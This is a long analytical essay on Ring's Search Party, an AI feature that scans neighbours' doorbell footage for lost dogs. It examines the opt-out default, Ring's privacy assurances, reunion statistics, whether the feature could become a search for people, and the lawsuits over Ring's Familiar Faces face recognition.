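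In her 2026 article, Tuohy went further, arguing that Ring says owners are in complete control, yet it turned Search Party on for everyone, "demonstrating that it has the control". She added that nothing guarantees the present defaults will last. Her first point seems right, because owners can refuse each new use of their video, but Ring decides which uses are on by default. Her second point is a warning about what Ring could do, and it matters more the more one worries about searches for people. Ring's record so far is mixed, since it left face recognition for owners to turn on but turned on the dog search for them.

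If Ring asked every owner to choose, Search Party would lose fewer cameras than if the feature were off until owners turned it on. Johnson and Goldstein (2003) compared these approaches in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, an online experiment on organ donation with 161 people. One group imagined moving to a state where they weren't donors unless they signed up, and 42% chose to be donors. Another imagined a state where they were donors unless they declined, and 82% stayed donors. A third group had no default and had to choose, and 79% chose to be donors.

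Donating organs is very different from sharing doorbell video, and the people in the experiment were making a hypothetical choice. They also had to answer, while app users can dismiss a question. Still, the experiment suggests that much of the apparent reluctance under an opt-in rule comes from people never getting around to choosing. Ring could show each owner a single screen the next time they open the app, with "yes" and "no" the same size. If close to 79% said yes, the search would lose very little coverage on a street with many cameras. It would lose more in places with few cameras and among owners who rarely open the app.

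Ring evidently considers it practical to ask owners for permission, since it does so for every fire and every matching clip. Asking them once before enrolling their cameras might have spared it some of the trouble in February. BGR attributes the negative reaction to the advertisement to the automatic enrollment of cameras that save video to the cloud, and says people realized their footage might be used for purposes beyond their control. Many of those owners may have first heard of Search Party from a television commercial, after their cameras had been part of it for three months.

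### How many owners take part, and whether the default has changed

Ring publicizes the number of dogs reunited through Search Party, but it has not published how many cameras take part or how many owners have opted out. Ring must know the participation rate, since the software has to check each camera's setting before a search.

A low opt-out rate would not show that most owners like the feature, because owners who have never heard of it also leave it on. Research on defaults strongly suggests that there are many such owners. It would be more useful to know what share of owners who open the Search Party menu turn the search off, and whether that share jumped after the Super Bowl. That figure would still leave out people who returned their cameras.

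The default doesn't seem to have changed since February 2026. After the backlash, Siminoff told The New York Times that future ads would have fewer maps, but that doesn't affect the setting. BGR still described enrollment as automatic in June, and Consumer Reports' guide still listed both parts of Search Party as on by default in September.

Those accounts all describe the American service. It is less clear whether Search Party was also on by default for British owners when it reached the UK in October. Wilmot wrote beforehand of "participating Ring camera owners", which could describe either an opt-in or an opt-out system. The default matters more legally in Britain, where data protection law doesn't accept silence or inactivity as consent, though a company can sometimes rely on other grounds, such as its legitimate interests.

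## What Ring said the feature would and would not do

Ring's main defense of Search Party is that camera owners control their own video. Siminoff argued this before the launch and again in interviews after the Super Bowl, when he and Ring's spokespeople also listed things the feature doesn't do. Owners can confirm some of these assurances in the app but have only Ring's word for the others.

### Ring's case

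Siminoff said in Amazon's February announcement that when a dog went missing in the past, "the best you could do was drive up and down the neighborhood" shouting its name. A Ring spokesperson told Futurism, a technology site, that Search Party "does what neighbors have done for generations", with better technology.

In the autumn of 2025, Siminoff explained to Nilay Patel, host of The Verge's podcast Decoder, that neighbors lack the time to check their recordings. Patel returned to the interview after the game in *Let's talk about Ring, lost dogs, and the surveillance state* (Patel, 2026). Someone with eight cameras gets motion alerts all day, Siminoff said, and "no human being can parse all this data". He asked Patel to imagine a street where every house had kept the same security guard for ten or twenty years. If a dog went missing, the guards would call each other and one of them would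 soon find it. Patel answered that such a neighborhood "might suck". Siminoff called that a fair challenge, but said people in dangerous places would want the security.

Search Party is more limited than the guards, because Ring's software reports a sighting only to the household whose camera filmed it. Siminoff described each house to Patel as "its own node", whose owner decides whether to take part in anything. He had told GeekWire that year, "You give 100% control to your customers."

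In March 2026, Ring's Jamie Siminoff compared responding to an alert with finding a dog in your backyard, reading its collar and deciding whether to call the number. TechCrunch's *Ring's Jamie Siminoff has been trying to calm privacy fears* (2026) reports the comparison and his view that doing nothing counts as opting out. The comparison describes the alert well but leaves out the search, which checks a camera owner's recordings before the alert is sent.

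Ring has a decent answer to that objection. A neighbor who searched a day of clips by hand would see everyone who walked past, whereas Search Party picks out a clip that seems to show the dog. The software may be less intrusive for anyone who mainly minds being watched by other people.

### Whether the critics misunderstood

Siminoff told Pogue in mid-February that the response to the advertisement was "definitely an overreaction", and that the people overreacting "don't necessarily know how it's working".

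He had some grounds for this. In January, a post on X falsely claimed that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could access Ring cameras. Brown reported for CNN, in *Amazon's Ring cancels controversial partnership with tech company Flock amid privacy concerns*, that the post got nearly two million views and that at least one longtime customer canceled his subscription over it. Pogue found people still citing the Flock partnership after Ring had called it off. Flock was going to help run Community Requests and had no part in the dog search.

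Ring's better-informed critics, though, described the feature correctly and still objected to it. Siminoff also told Pogue that Ring had been "banging pots" about Search Party since September and had heard nothing back. The second claim isn't quite right. Tuohy published her objection to the default setting in the week of the announcement, and by early November EFF had sent Ring written questions, one of which compared Search Party to a search for people.

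Accounts of Siminoff's explanations have added to the confusion. Newser's *Leaked Ring Email* (2026), a summary of that week's interviews, reports him as saying that Search Party uses only clips from owners who opt in. Owners do have to opt in to share clips, but not for their footage to be searched. Newser may have misreported him.

### Five assurances

Ring's specific assurances come from its FAQ and two spokespeople, Yassi Yarger and Emma Daniels. Yarger spoke to The Verge just after the announcement, and Daniels spoke to The Verge and CNN around the Super Bowl.

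| Assurance | Who gave it, and when | What stands behind it | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nothing is shared automatically" | Ring's FAQ, undated | A limit built into the app | Mostly, by using the app |
| Search Party "does not use AI to identify pet owners or people" | Ring's FAQ, undated | A description of the present | No |
| It is "not capable of processing human biometrics" | Daniels, February 2026 | A description of the present, and perhaps a limit of the software | No |
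| Its footage is not included in Community Requests | Yarger, October 2025 | A company policy about how two features connect | In part |
| "Ring has no partnership with ICE" | Daniels, February 2026 | A description of the present, plus a policy on who may file requests | Only with documents from Ring or the government |

Ring's assurance that clips are shared only when the camera's owner chooses is the easiest to test. An owner can ignore an alert, then open the lost dog post and check whether a clip has appeared. Ring could change the rule with an update, but people would notice if clips started appearing without owners choosing to share them. The choice controls what leaves the owner's account, but not what leaves the camera. Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review* describes a service that runs entirely in the cloud, with no local storage.

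Ring's denial about identifying people applies only to Search Party. Its Familiar Faces feature does recognize faces, and Ring (2025) told EFF in written answers that this happens in the cloud. An outsider can see only which Search Party alerts arrive. If they all show dogs, that fits Ring's description, but it doesn't rule out processing that never produces an alert.

Ring's wording on biometrics has shifted. In October 2025, Yarger said the feature was "not designed to process human biometrics", according to *Ring’s new Search Party feature is on by default*. Four months later, when The Verge pressed Daniels about tracking people, she said the features "are not capable of that today", as Janjevic (2026) reported for the broadcaster DW in *Ring cuts surveillance firm ties amid Super bowl ad outcry*. Later that month, after a leaked email from Siminoff had raised the prospect of wider uses,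 Ring said that Search Party "does not process human biometrics or track people", according to Engadget's *Ring could be planning to expand Search Party feature beyond dogs*.

These three claims are different. People often use software for things its makers never designed it for, and a company can choose not to do something its software could do. "Not capable" is the strongest claim, and it could well be true. A network trained only on dogs would still turn a picture of a person into a list of numbers, but those numbers would probably be of little use for telling people apart. Ring hasn't disclosed which network it uses, so nobody outside the company can check the claim. Even if Daniels was right, her statement applies only to one piece of software, which Ring can replace.

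The word "biometrics" also doesn't cover searches based on clothing. Pogue quotes the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asking about searches for people whose T-shirts carry certain political messages. Software could run such a search without measuring anyone's face or body. Ring's later wording is better because "or track people" covers these searches too.

In written questions, EFF asked Ring whether it could, if police compelled it, list every camera that had detected a particular person's face, and whether Amazon had discussed this with the police. Ring answered both questions with one word, "No." The obstacle may be the "database isolation" Ring mentions elsewhere in its answers, or it may be that nobody at Ring has built such a search. The reason matters because a company can build a missing tool more easily than it can redesign how it stores data.

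Yarger's assurance means that a dog match doesn't feed into Community Requests, the system police use to ask for video. Ring camera owners can see that the two features have separate settings and notices, but not whether the underlying systems are separate. The phrase "Search Party footage" is a little misleading because Search Party searches the owner's ordinary saved video, and the owner can send the same clip to the police in answer to a request. Local public safety agencies can also see Neighbors posts, so an officer could presumably watch a clip that someone had shared there to help find a dog.

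**Immigration enforcement.** Daniels told CNN that Ring gives ICE no "videos, feeds, or back-end access". Siminoff told Pogue that Ring had "Zero" involvement with ICE and, when asked whether it fed ICE any data, said "Never have". Ring also allows only local agencies to file Community Requests. Daniels added that Ring was not aware of any immigration-related requests or legal demands, but this is a weaker assurance because Ring may not always know why an agency wants a clip. IBTimes UK's *Can ICE Access Ring Cameras and Track People Using AI* quotes a Ring statement acknowledging that the company may receive "legally valid and binding demands". A court order could therefore override both Ring's policy and the owner's choice.

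An unpaid arrangement between Ring and a federal agency might not leave the public record that a paid contract normally would. Ring has at least one unpaid arrangement with a police contractor, Axon, the Taser maker that handles Community Requests. Siminoff told Pogue that "no money trades hands" between the two companies. In a letter of February 26, 2026, Krishnamoorthi (2026) asked Siminoff for any contracts, memoranda or agreements between Ring and federal agencies, and for internal documents about using Search Party or other doorbell features to identify individuals. Those documents would let outsiders check the assurance about ICE and see whether Ring had considered searches for people.

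An independent audit could test the claims about what happens on Ring's servers. In 2025, Senator Markey asked Amazon about privacy assessments or outside audits of Ring's biometric practices. Amazon (2025) replied by citing assessments by Ring's "dedicated internal privacy and security teams". Outsiders have a reason to want more than the company's word, because in 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused Ring of letting employees and contractors access customers' recordings. Pogue reports that Ring settled for $5.8 million and changed its security procedures, without admitting to all the charges.

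### How long the assurances are good for

Ring put nearly all of these assurances in the present tense and avoided promising more. CNBC (2025) reported that on the day Siminoff introduced Search Party, he said there could be other applications in the future. Yarger told The Verge that Ring had no plans for now to search for specific individuals. Daniels said she knew of no such work, but that Ring doesn't comment on "feature road maps". When EFF asked for a promise that Familiar Faces would always stay off by default, Ring replied that customers control whether to turn it on, which doesn't commit Ring to keeping that default.

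Siminoff gave TechCrunch a similar answer about reading license plates. He said that Ring was "definitely not" working on it, then added that it was "very hard to say we're never going to do something". The answer is honest, and few technology companies would rule out a product forever. It also means that accurate statements about Search Party today offer little comfort to people who worry about what it might become.

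Siminoff came closest to a lasting commitment in the interview with Patel. Patel suggested that police might one day insist on getting video directly from Ring's servers, to be sure it was genuine, and that owners would then lose some control. "Not how it's built and not while I'm here," Siminoff replied. But by his own account, that commitment depends partly on who runs the company. Ring scaled back its work with the police the last time he left and revived it when he returned. When Patel asked about that reversal, Siminoff said that "different leadership does different things".

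### The advertisement and the documentation

Much of what alarmed viewers about the map was accurate. One post sets off a search of many households' video at once. According to Amazon's announcement, nearby participating cameras "automatically begin looking for potential matches" after a report.

The advertisement was less accurate about what happens next. Under the process described on Ring's help page, the dog's family would hear nothing until a camera's owner responded to the alert, but the "Milo Match" box makes it look as if the system had found the dog and only had to tell his family. The software searches saved clips, but viewers could take the spreading blue rings to mean that the cameras were switching on for the search.

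Under the rules in Ring's documentation, a lost dog's owner could piece together its route only if several neighbors each chose to share a clip. Some viewers thought the cameras would follow the dog from house to house, and even Holman (2026), reporting for The New York Times, wrote that the feature uses images from Ring's cameras "to trace a lost pet's wanderings across a neighborhood". Ring's own system has to identify which camera made each match to send the alerts, so it would have the information to reconstruct the route whether or not anyone shared.

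BGR also noted that Ring advertised the feature as free to everyone without saying whether people could opt out. In his letter, Krishnamoorthi quotes an explanation of the alert and the choice to share as if it came from the commercial, but his footnote cites Ring's help page. He had evidently read the documentation and still objected to the search.

Siminoff said on Good Morning America's *Ring privacy concerns after Super Bowl ad backlash* (2026) that he "didn't expect" the reaction, and described Ring's strategy as "privacy first". He has since said several times that he would change the map. He told Pogue that he would have used that moment to explain that a Ring customer gets an alert and can "choose to contact them or not". He told TechCrunch, "It wasn't our job to try to poke anyone," and said in his New York Times interview that the image of the rings may have "triggered" people.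 Tuohy replied that graphics were not the problem and asked him where Ring would draw the line.

Siminoff's new version of the advertisement would have corrected the worst omission by showing that a person decides whether to share each clip. Viewers would still not have learned that the search was already on for their own cameras. Siminoff had regrets about the advertisement, but he told Pogue that he had no intention of shutting the feature down.

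## How many dogs it has found

### The published counts

Jassy's count of 99 dogs in 90 days is still the most exact figure for Search Party's reunions. That is 1.1 a day, in line with the advertisement's "more than a dog a day". Pogue, who interviewed Siminoff the week after the game, gave nearly the same figure, writing that over 100 Ring customers got their dogs back in the first 90 days.

Ring has not published a later total. In August 2026 its product page still said "over a dog a day since launch", which would mean at least 265 dogs by the start of that month. But Ring was already using almost the same words in February, when it opened the service to people without cameras. That should have brought in many more searches, so either they produced few extra reunions or Ring hasn't updated the line.

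Ring's *What Every Pet Owner Should Know Before The 4th of July* (2026) warns that shelters take in 30% to 60% more lost pets in the days after the holiday. It says Search Party can reunite pets with their families "in as little as 30 minutes", but gives no total of dogs found. Ring has not published a count for the holiday since.

Ring also hasn't explained how it decides that Search Party helped a dog get home. Owners can update their posts when the dog is back, and Ring invites them to email their stories. A count based on those reports would miss dogs whose owners forget to update the post, and it could include dogs that wandered home by themselves during a search.

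### What the feature added in four reunions

Ring and Amazon both told the story of Nyx, the dog from Wichita, on February 2, but their accounts differ on Search Party's role. Nyx had escaped by digging under the backyard fence. His owner, Kylee, noticed about ten minutes after letting the dogs out, and posted in Neighbors while her boyfriend searched on foot. In Amazon's version, a neighbor used Search Party to share a video of Nyx, which was Kylee's only lead. Ring's version doesn't mention a Search Party alert, and says a neighbor commented that someone had appeared on their camera with a similar dog, then arranged a meeting.

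Search Party produced the lead if one of its alerts led the neighbor to the clip. Amazon's version suggests this happened, but neither account confirms it. The neighbor may instead have read the post and remembered the visitor, which could have happened through the Neighbors app without any AI.

Someone also already had Nyx by then, and he had a microchip, so a vet or shelter might have traced Kylee anyway, though she pointed out that not everyone knows to check for a chip. The neighbor's message probably saved her hours or days of worry. Without it, she might not have got Nyx back if the person who had him assumed he was a stray.

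Jassy's post on X featured Lainey, the dog from Arizona, according to The Debrief. AARP's *Have Fido or Sparkles Gone Missing?* reports that a couple of neighbors received alerts and contacted her owner, Kurt Leichtentritt, but Lainey had gone by the time he reached them. Several hours later, another person found her and kept her until he arrived. It is unclear whether that person had received an alert. The software had apparently recognized Lainey, but a saved clip shows only where a dog was, and someone still has to catch it.

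In Ring's account of Truffle, the Labrador from California, a neighbor saw him twice in the same area and phoned his owner after the second sighting. Ring mentions no camera match. The clearest evidence that an alert mattered comes from Chris, the camera owner in Florida, who said he wouldn't have been checking his cameras without one. All four stories come from Ring's publicity, so they are presumably among its best examples. They show that the feature can work, but "helped reunite" seems to cover anything from finding the dog to providing a place to post about it.

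### The success rate critics quoted

The advertisement itself supplied the numbers for an unflattering calculation, since it said that 10 million pets go missing each year just before boasting of a dog a day. Engadget used the 10 million and Jassy's count to estimate a success rate of about 0.005%. The arithmetic is roughly right:

99 dogs ÷ 90 days × 365 days ≈ 400 dogs a year

400 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.004%

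Family Handyman generously read "more than a dog a day" as three dogs a day and still got only about 0.011%.

But Search Party never searched for most of those 10 million pets. Many are cats, which it doesn't look for. Many of the dogs belong to people who had never heard of the feature, or who live where few houses have Ring cameras. For nearly all of the 90 days Jassy counted, only Ring camera owners could start a search. Dividing the number of dogs found by all missing pets therefore understates how often a search succeeds.

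Search Party's 400 dogs are still a small share of the total when cats are left out. *Frequency of Lost Dogs and Cats in the United States* (Weiss, Slater and Lord, 2012) estimated from a telephone survey that about 10.9 million American dogs had gone missing at least once in five years. That is about 2.2 million dogs a year, but half of the lost dogs in the survey had gone missing more than once. The survey recorded the number of losses in ranges, such as two to five, and taking the lowest number in each range gives an average of 2.4 losses per dog, or about 5 million losses a year. The 400 dogs would be 0.008% of those.

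The same calculation for cats also gives about 5 million losses a year, so the advertisement's 10 million is plausible if it counts each time a pet goes missing. But Ring's blog post says more than 10 million *dogs* go missing every year. This figure is close to the researchers' estimate for five years, so someone may have mistaken a five-year figure for an annual one.

Using the million lost-or-found posts a year on Neighbors as the denominator would at least limit the count to people who used Ring's app, and would give a rate of 0.04%. But the million includes cats, pets that people have found, and probably several posts about the same animal. Some lost dog posts can't start a search, since Fox News reports that a post has to qualify first. The figure also dates from before Search Party launched.

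The million posts still give an upper limit on the number of searches, because every search needs a lost dog post and only some of the posts are about lost dogs. So if the total has stayed near a million, Search Party must have helped bring home more than 0.04% of the dogs it searched for.

| What the 400 dogs a year are compared with | Number a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing pets, from the advertisement | 10 million | 0.004% |
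| Times a dog goes missing, calculated from Weiss and colleagues | At least 5 million | At most 0.008% |
| Lost or found pet posts on Neighbors | 1 million | 0.04% |
| Dogs for which someone started a search | Not published | Unknown |

Only the last row would show how well a search works, and Ring has not published that number. If owners started searches for 1,000 dogs in the first 90 days, about 10% ended in a reunion that Ring counts; if they started searches for 10,000, about 1% did. A 10% rate would be impressive for a free service that takes a few minutes to use, but at 1%, owners would do better to put most of their effort elsewhere.

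The critics' percentage does show how little of the country's lost-pet problem Search Party has solved so far. That is a fair reply to Amazon, which called the scale of the feature's possible impact "enormous", and to anyone who thinks the benefit obviously justifies searching so many households' video. Engadget accepted that the rate would rise as more people used the feature.

### How many dogs would have come home anyway

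Even a count of searches wouldn't show how many of the 99 dogs got home because of Search Party, since most lost dogs get home without it. The best evidence for this is the survey by Weiss and colleagues. In autumn 2010, interviewers called random landline numbers across the United States and reached 2,587 households, of which 1,015 had owned a dog or cat in the past five years. They asked each household about at most one dog and one cat. Of 815 dogs, 110 had gone missing at least once, and owners had recovered 101 of the 109 whose outcome they reported (93%, with a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 97%).

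The owners of the 101 recovered dogs gave these as the main way they got the dog back:

| How the dog got home | Share of recovered dogs |
|---|---|
| Owner searched the neighborhood | 49% |
| Dog returned by itself | 20% |
| Someone used its tag or microchip to contact the owner | 15% |
| Neighbor brought it home | 7% |
| Owner visited or contacted animal control | 6% |
| Other | 4% |

Searching the neighborhood recovered about half of these dogs, so the old method worked better than Siminoff implies when he complains that owners could once do no better than drive around shouting the dog's name. Search Party automates part of this method, the most successful one, and can check places the owner hasn't reached yet, which gives some reason to expect it to work. Julie Castle, who runs Best Friends Animal Society, a partner of Ring, told AARP that around 70% of lost dogs stay within a few blocks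 of home. Those dogs are within range of nearby cameras, but they are also the easiest to find on foot.

Search Party probably saved more than seven of Jassy's 99 dogs, which is about how many would be left if 93% had come home anyway. The survey counted a dog as lost if its owner thought it was, including dogs that had been gone "longer than expected". Many of those were probably back before anyone would have thought of posting a photo. Dogs that stay missing long enough for a search are harder to recover.

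If four in five of the 101 recovered dogs came home before their owners would have started a search, which is a guess, then 28 dogs were still missing at that point. Of those, 20 (71%) came home later and eight never did. At that rate, about 70 of the 99 dogs Ring counts would have come home without Search Party, and about 29 would not have. Ring's dogs may also have been easier to recover, since a camera had usually seen them close to home. A few dozen dogs saved in three months seems a reasonable estimate, but the true number could be much lower.

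The survey also missed households without a landline, relied on people's memories, and took place before most people had a doorbell camera or a neighborhood app. Only eight dogs were never recovered, too few to show much about what would have helped find them. Six of the eight owners had searched the neighborhood, and four had posted online.

A dog that would have come home anyway can still benefit from coming home sooner. It spends less time near traffic and may avoid a shelter, which might hold it for only three to five days, according to AARP. So counting only the dogs that would otherwise have been lost for good would understate how much Search Party helps owners.

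### How Ring could measure the benefit

Ring could answer most of these questions with records it already has. It could publish the number of dogs searched for, the share that got home by any means, the number of alerts, and the number of false matches, which can falsely raise an owner's hopes. The typical time from post to reunion would also be more useful than "in as little as 30 minutes", which describes only the fastest cases.

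None of that would show what would have happened without the feature. Ring would need a comparison group, and dogs that had only an ordinary post wouldn't be a good enough one, because owners who start a search may be more determined or live near more cameras. Refusing searches to randomly chosen owners would solve this problem, but few people would defend doing that to someone whose dog is missing.

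Ring opened Search Party to people without Ring cameras on February 2, which allows a better test. These people could already post about lost dogs, so Ring could check whether their dogs came home more often or sooner once they could also start searches. It could use camera owners, whose access didn't change, to account for season and weather. The Super Bowl six days later complicates the comparison because it brought in new users and prompted some owners to switch the search off. Ring would also have to contact people who never updated their posts.

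Ring's plan to add cats gives it another chance to measure whether the search helps. It could introduce the cat search in randomly chosen cities first and compare recoveries there with those elsewhere. If each cat were assigned at random, about 290 cats in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise in recoveries from 70% to 80%. Randomizing by city would require more cats, because those in the same city share streets and cameras. With around a million posts a year about lost or found pets, Ring should easily find enough cases. There is also more room for improvement with cats than with dogs, because owners in the 2010 survey recovered only 75% of their lost cats.

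### The shelter program

Ring has promised $1 million to equip animal shelters with cameras, to help identify lost dogs that someone has already picked up. A shelter's camera might film a dog that its owner has reported missing, and staff would then get an alert. By comparison, Pogue puts the cost of the Super Bowl advertisement at $8 million.

Many dogs in shelters could use help getting back to their owners. According to *Search Methods Used to Locate Missing Cats*, a study that also covers dogs, owners usually reclaim 26% to 40% of stray dogs that enter shelters. Some of the rest have no owner looking for them, but others probably have owners who don't know where they are.

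It is less clear that cameras are the right tool. Unless Ring makes an exception for shelters, a shelter's camera would help only if the shelter is near the owner's home and the dog passes the camera outdoors. Petco Love Lost, a free service run by another of Ring's partners, already compares photos of lost pets with a database of about 250,000 animals, including shelter intake records. It repeats the search when a new animal is added and can find a pet in a shelter miles away.

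Shelters can also return many dogs by other means. Harman's *Animal shelters work to get more lost dogs home* describes a month-long challenge in which Best Friends' partner organizations tried proven tactics from a list and reunited nearly 500 dogs with their families. That is more than Search Party would find in a year at its early rate, though, as with Search Party, some of those dogs would have got home anyway. Ring has not reported how many shelters have received cameras or whether any dog has got home because of one.

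## Whether a search for dogs could become a search for people

Ring has not extended Search Party to people and has published nothing showing that it is building such a search. Critics worry that the change would be easy because the hard part, a network of private cameras that someone can search on request, is already in place, and Ring can change what the network looks for with software. They are mostly right about searches by clothing, which Ring could build largely from features it already runs. A search by face would take more work and would meet legal obstacles in several states.

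### The critics' case

Two days after the Super Bowl, EFF wrote that Ring's advertisement pointed to a future in which household gadgets use biometrics to "identify, track, and locate anything". Ring already had one feature that recognizes faces at a single house and another that searches the cameras of many houses, and EFF thought it "doesn't take much to imagine" the company combining them. EFF had warned in November 2025 that in a city full of cameras with face recognition, someone could trace all of a person's movements "with the click of a button" or identify everyone at a particular place.

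The ACLU asked what a power used on "puppies today" might be used for next, and suggested immigration searches and searches for people in political T-shirts. It said AI surveillance networks had already gathered vast amounts of data on the messages on bumper stickers and yard signs. It also gave a commercial reason to expect more uses. A service like Search Party works better with more cameras, so a new company with better cameras but few customers can't match it. Each further use of the network would presumably add to that advantage. The ACLU also said that unless owners turn on end-to-end encryption, the company storing their video "100% has control over it", whatever its policy.

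Markey (2026) wrote to Amazon's chief executive on February 11 that the technology behind Search Party "can just as easily search for and identify individual humans". In a letter to Siminoff on February 26, Krishnamoorthi pointed out that Ring cameras are also in and around hospitals, schools, clinics and courthouses, where a record of who came and went is sensitive in itself. As a precedent, he cited Texas authorities' use of Flock's 83,000 license plate cameras to track down a woman who had had an abortion. Some of those cameras were in states that protect access to abortion, and many of the people who installed them presumably did not expect them to be used for such a search.

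Krishnamoorthi and Markey both overstated some points in their letters. Krishnamoorthi objected to Ring scanning "round-the-clock footage" on its own initiative, but a dog search starts when a user posts about a dog, runs for a few hours and looks mainly at motion-triggered clips. Markey's phrase "just as easily" leaves out the technical work needed to adapt a dog search to people. He also treated Search Party and Familiar Faces as products of one image recognition technology, but named only Familiar Faces when he told Amazon what to discontinue.

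The argument about cost is stronger. Krishnamoorthi, citing a 2023 news report, said about 10 million Americans had Ring doorbells. They bought and installed the cameras, and they pay for the electricity and internet. A company or government that proposed a network of that size to look for people would have to fund it and persuade millions of households to join. Ring built its network by selling doorbells, then included eligible cameras in the search by default.

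Ring has already used its existing cameras for another kind of detection with Fire Watch, which looks for signs of fire. That is a limited precedent for finding a particular person, because the software would have to tell people apart, while detecting smoke doesn't require distinguishing one fire from another.

### What a search for people would need

A search for people could reuse most of the steps in a dog search.

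| Part of a dog search | Could a search for people reuse it? | What Ring would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor cameras with the feature on | Yes | Nothing |
| Saved video | Yes, the clips already show people | Nothing |
| Finding the subject in the picture | Yes, Ring already sends alerts about people | Very little |
| Turning the subject into a list of numbers | The method, but not a network trained on dogs | A network trained on faces, bodies or clothing |
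| Comparing lists against a threshold | Yes | A new threshold, tested on people |
| The post that starts the search | Partly | Rules on who may search for whom |
| The match alert | Yes, if camera owners still decide what to share | A direct report to the searcher, if they don't |

The fourth row shows the main technical gap, which is narrow. FaceNet, a system for recognizing human faces that Google researchers published in 2015, popularized training on sets of three pictures, two of the same individual and one of another. People working on dog matching borrowed the method from face recognition. Ring also runs face recognition already, so it has some of the technology it would need.

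Ring was planning a search for cats in 2025, Tom's Guide reported, but still hasn't added one. This is slight evidence against the critics, because Ring should have added it by now if changing the target were trivial. But the matching itself is probably not the obstacle, since Kudryavtsev and colleagues ranked the right cat first more often than the right dog when they tested cropped photos. Cats also wander off and come back by themselves, which could lead to many pointless searches.

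The "database isolation" that Ring mentioned to EFF presumably prevents a single query from running across everyone's data at once. It would be less of an obstacle to a search that compares the same photo with each account's clips in turn and reports any match to that account's owner. Ring hasn't published how Search Party is built, but Siminoff's description of each house as its own node fits this kind of design, which would also work for a photo of a person.

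For anyone worried about tracking, the alert matters most, because today it tells each household only about its own match. If Ring kept that rule, a search for a person would be an appeal for volunteers, with the system checking their recordings for them. To follow someone through a neighborhood, the searcher would have to see all the matches together, without waiting for the owners to respond. Ring's system already holds that information, so the main barrier to using it for tracking is Ring's rule about who sees the results, which Ring can change.

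### Searching without faces

One way to search for people is face recognition, which compares measurements of a face with those of a known face. It can recognize someone weeks later in different clothes, but it needs a fairly close, clear view. Ring told EFF that Familiar Faces, its face recognition feature, concentrates on people close enough to the door "to actually see and greet them", and that it would run on Ring's 2K and 4K devices. Search Party runs on all Ring doorbells and outdoor cameras, so a face search would cover fewer cameras and less of the street in front of each.

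A search by appearance looks for a description, such as a tall man in a red jacket with a backpack. It works even when the camera sees him from behind or from across the road. It doesn't produce his name, and it fails once he takes off the jacket.

According to Amazon's help page *Use Ring AI Features with Alexa+*, owners can already use Ring's Video Search to search their own recordings for people, packages, vehicles and animals, with questions such as "Did you see any black cats?" A related feature describes visitors aloud, for example as a pizza delivery man at the front door. Combining Video Search with Search Party would create a way to search for people by description across a neighborhood.

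Ring's assurance about human biometrics wouldn't rule out searching for a person by their clothing. It's less clear whether it would rule out a search by height or build, and EFF counts the way a person walks as a biometric.

A description is a poor way to find a stranger in a whole day of video, but a good way to follow someone who has already been seen once. Suppose that 300 cameras each save 20 clips of people over a twelve-hour day, or 6,000 clips in all, and that 2% of passersby wear a red jacket. A search of the whole day for red jackets returns

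6,000 × 0.02 = 120 clips

and most of them show the wrong person. Now suppose the searcher has one clip of the right person and wants the next. A walker covers about 400 meters in five minutes, and perhaps 20 of the cameras are within that distance. A twelve-hour day has 144 five-minute periods, so those cameras save this many clips of people in one of them:

20 × 20 ÷ 144 ≈ 2.8 clips

At each step, there would be about 2.8 × 0.02, or 0.06, wrong clips showing other people in red jackets. The searcher could usually follow the person from camera to camera by the jacket alone, and if the trail ended at a front door, the searcher would have an address and probably a name. If the person wore a black coat in January, when perhaps 40% of people do, there would be about 1.1 wrong clips at each step, and the searcher would soon be guessing. All these numbers are invented, and people on real streets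 arrive in bunches, but the gap between finding a person and following one is large enough that it would remain under different assumptions.

A face search doesn't need a first sighting, but scale is a bigger problem for it. If software wrongly matched one face in 10,000, the 6,000 clips a day would produce about three false matches every five days. A city with 100,000 such cameras would save 2 million clips of people a day and produce 200 false matches. A false match might send the police to the wrong person, whereas a mistaken dog match only makes a neighbor glance at a phone. EFF notes that face recognition has made more errors with some groups, most prominently dark-skinned women. Ring (2025) told Markey that it tests its face recognition across demographic groups but does not publish the detailed results.

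### Familiar Faces

Ring began offering Familiar Faces, its optional face recognition feature, in the US and Canada in December 2025. Owners who turn it on can name faces the camera has seen and get alerts such as "Emma at Front Door" instead of alerts that report only a person. Ring presents it as a way to reduce alerts about the family's own comings and goings. An owner can name up to 50 people, according to *Your Face on File* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post on doorbell cameras and face recognition.

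The software can recognize the 50 only by examining the face of everyone who comes near enough to the camera. According to EFF, that includes postal workers, political canvassers and children selling cookies. Ring leaves it to the owner to get their consent, and shows a message in the app that the law may require it. An owner can easily get consent from a sister or a babysitter, but it is harder to get from a courier who hasn't visited yet.

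Ring has given different accounts of how long it keeps faces that nobody has named. In early November 2025, it told EFF that it removes them if the person doesn't reappear within the owner's video storage period, which it gave as 30 to 180 days. Later that month, it told Markey the limit was 30 days. The help page that SmarterArticles describes says faces are removed after 30 days without being recognized. Under that wording, the face of a mail carrier who comes every day might never be removed. Named faces stay until the owner deletes them.

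Ring told Markey that people who want their data deleted have to ask the owner of each camera. Amazon says its drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day, so a driver who wanted their data deleted could have to ask at thousands of homes.

Familiar Faces uses the faces an owner has named only on that owner's cameras, and neighbors can't search them. This is the main difference between Familiar Faces and what EFF fears. To combine it with Search Party, Ring would have to let other people's cameras search for a face from one owner's account or from an outside photo. On cameras with Familiar Faces on, Ring has already done part of the work by turning recent visitors' faces into data it can compare. Ring hasn't said how many owners have turned the feature on. Because it is optional and needs a newer camera, a face search built on it would start with far fewer cameras than the dog search has,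 unless Ring changed the default.

### The lawsuits over Familiar Faces

Charles Sigwalt, who lives in Virginia, sued Amazon and Ring in federal court in Washington state on June 1, 2026. Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature* describes a proposed class action over facial recognition of visitors, delivery workers, neighbors and passersby. Sigwalt is seeking at least $5 million, according to Engadget's *Amazon, Ring sued for alleged privacy violations from facial recognition tools*. That is the threshold for bringing most large class actions in federal court, so the figure is probably a poor guide to what the plaintiffs hope to win.

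Hagens Berman, a law firm for the plaintiffs, now lists the case as *Ortega v. Amazon*, under the same case number, and says the plaintiffs have filed an amended complaint. They allege that Ring keeps the facial data of people who never agreed to it, for up to six months even when no camera owner has named them. They want damages and a court order to stop the practice.

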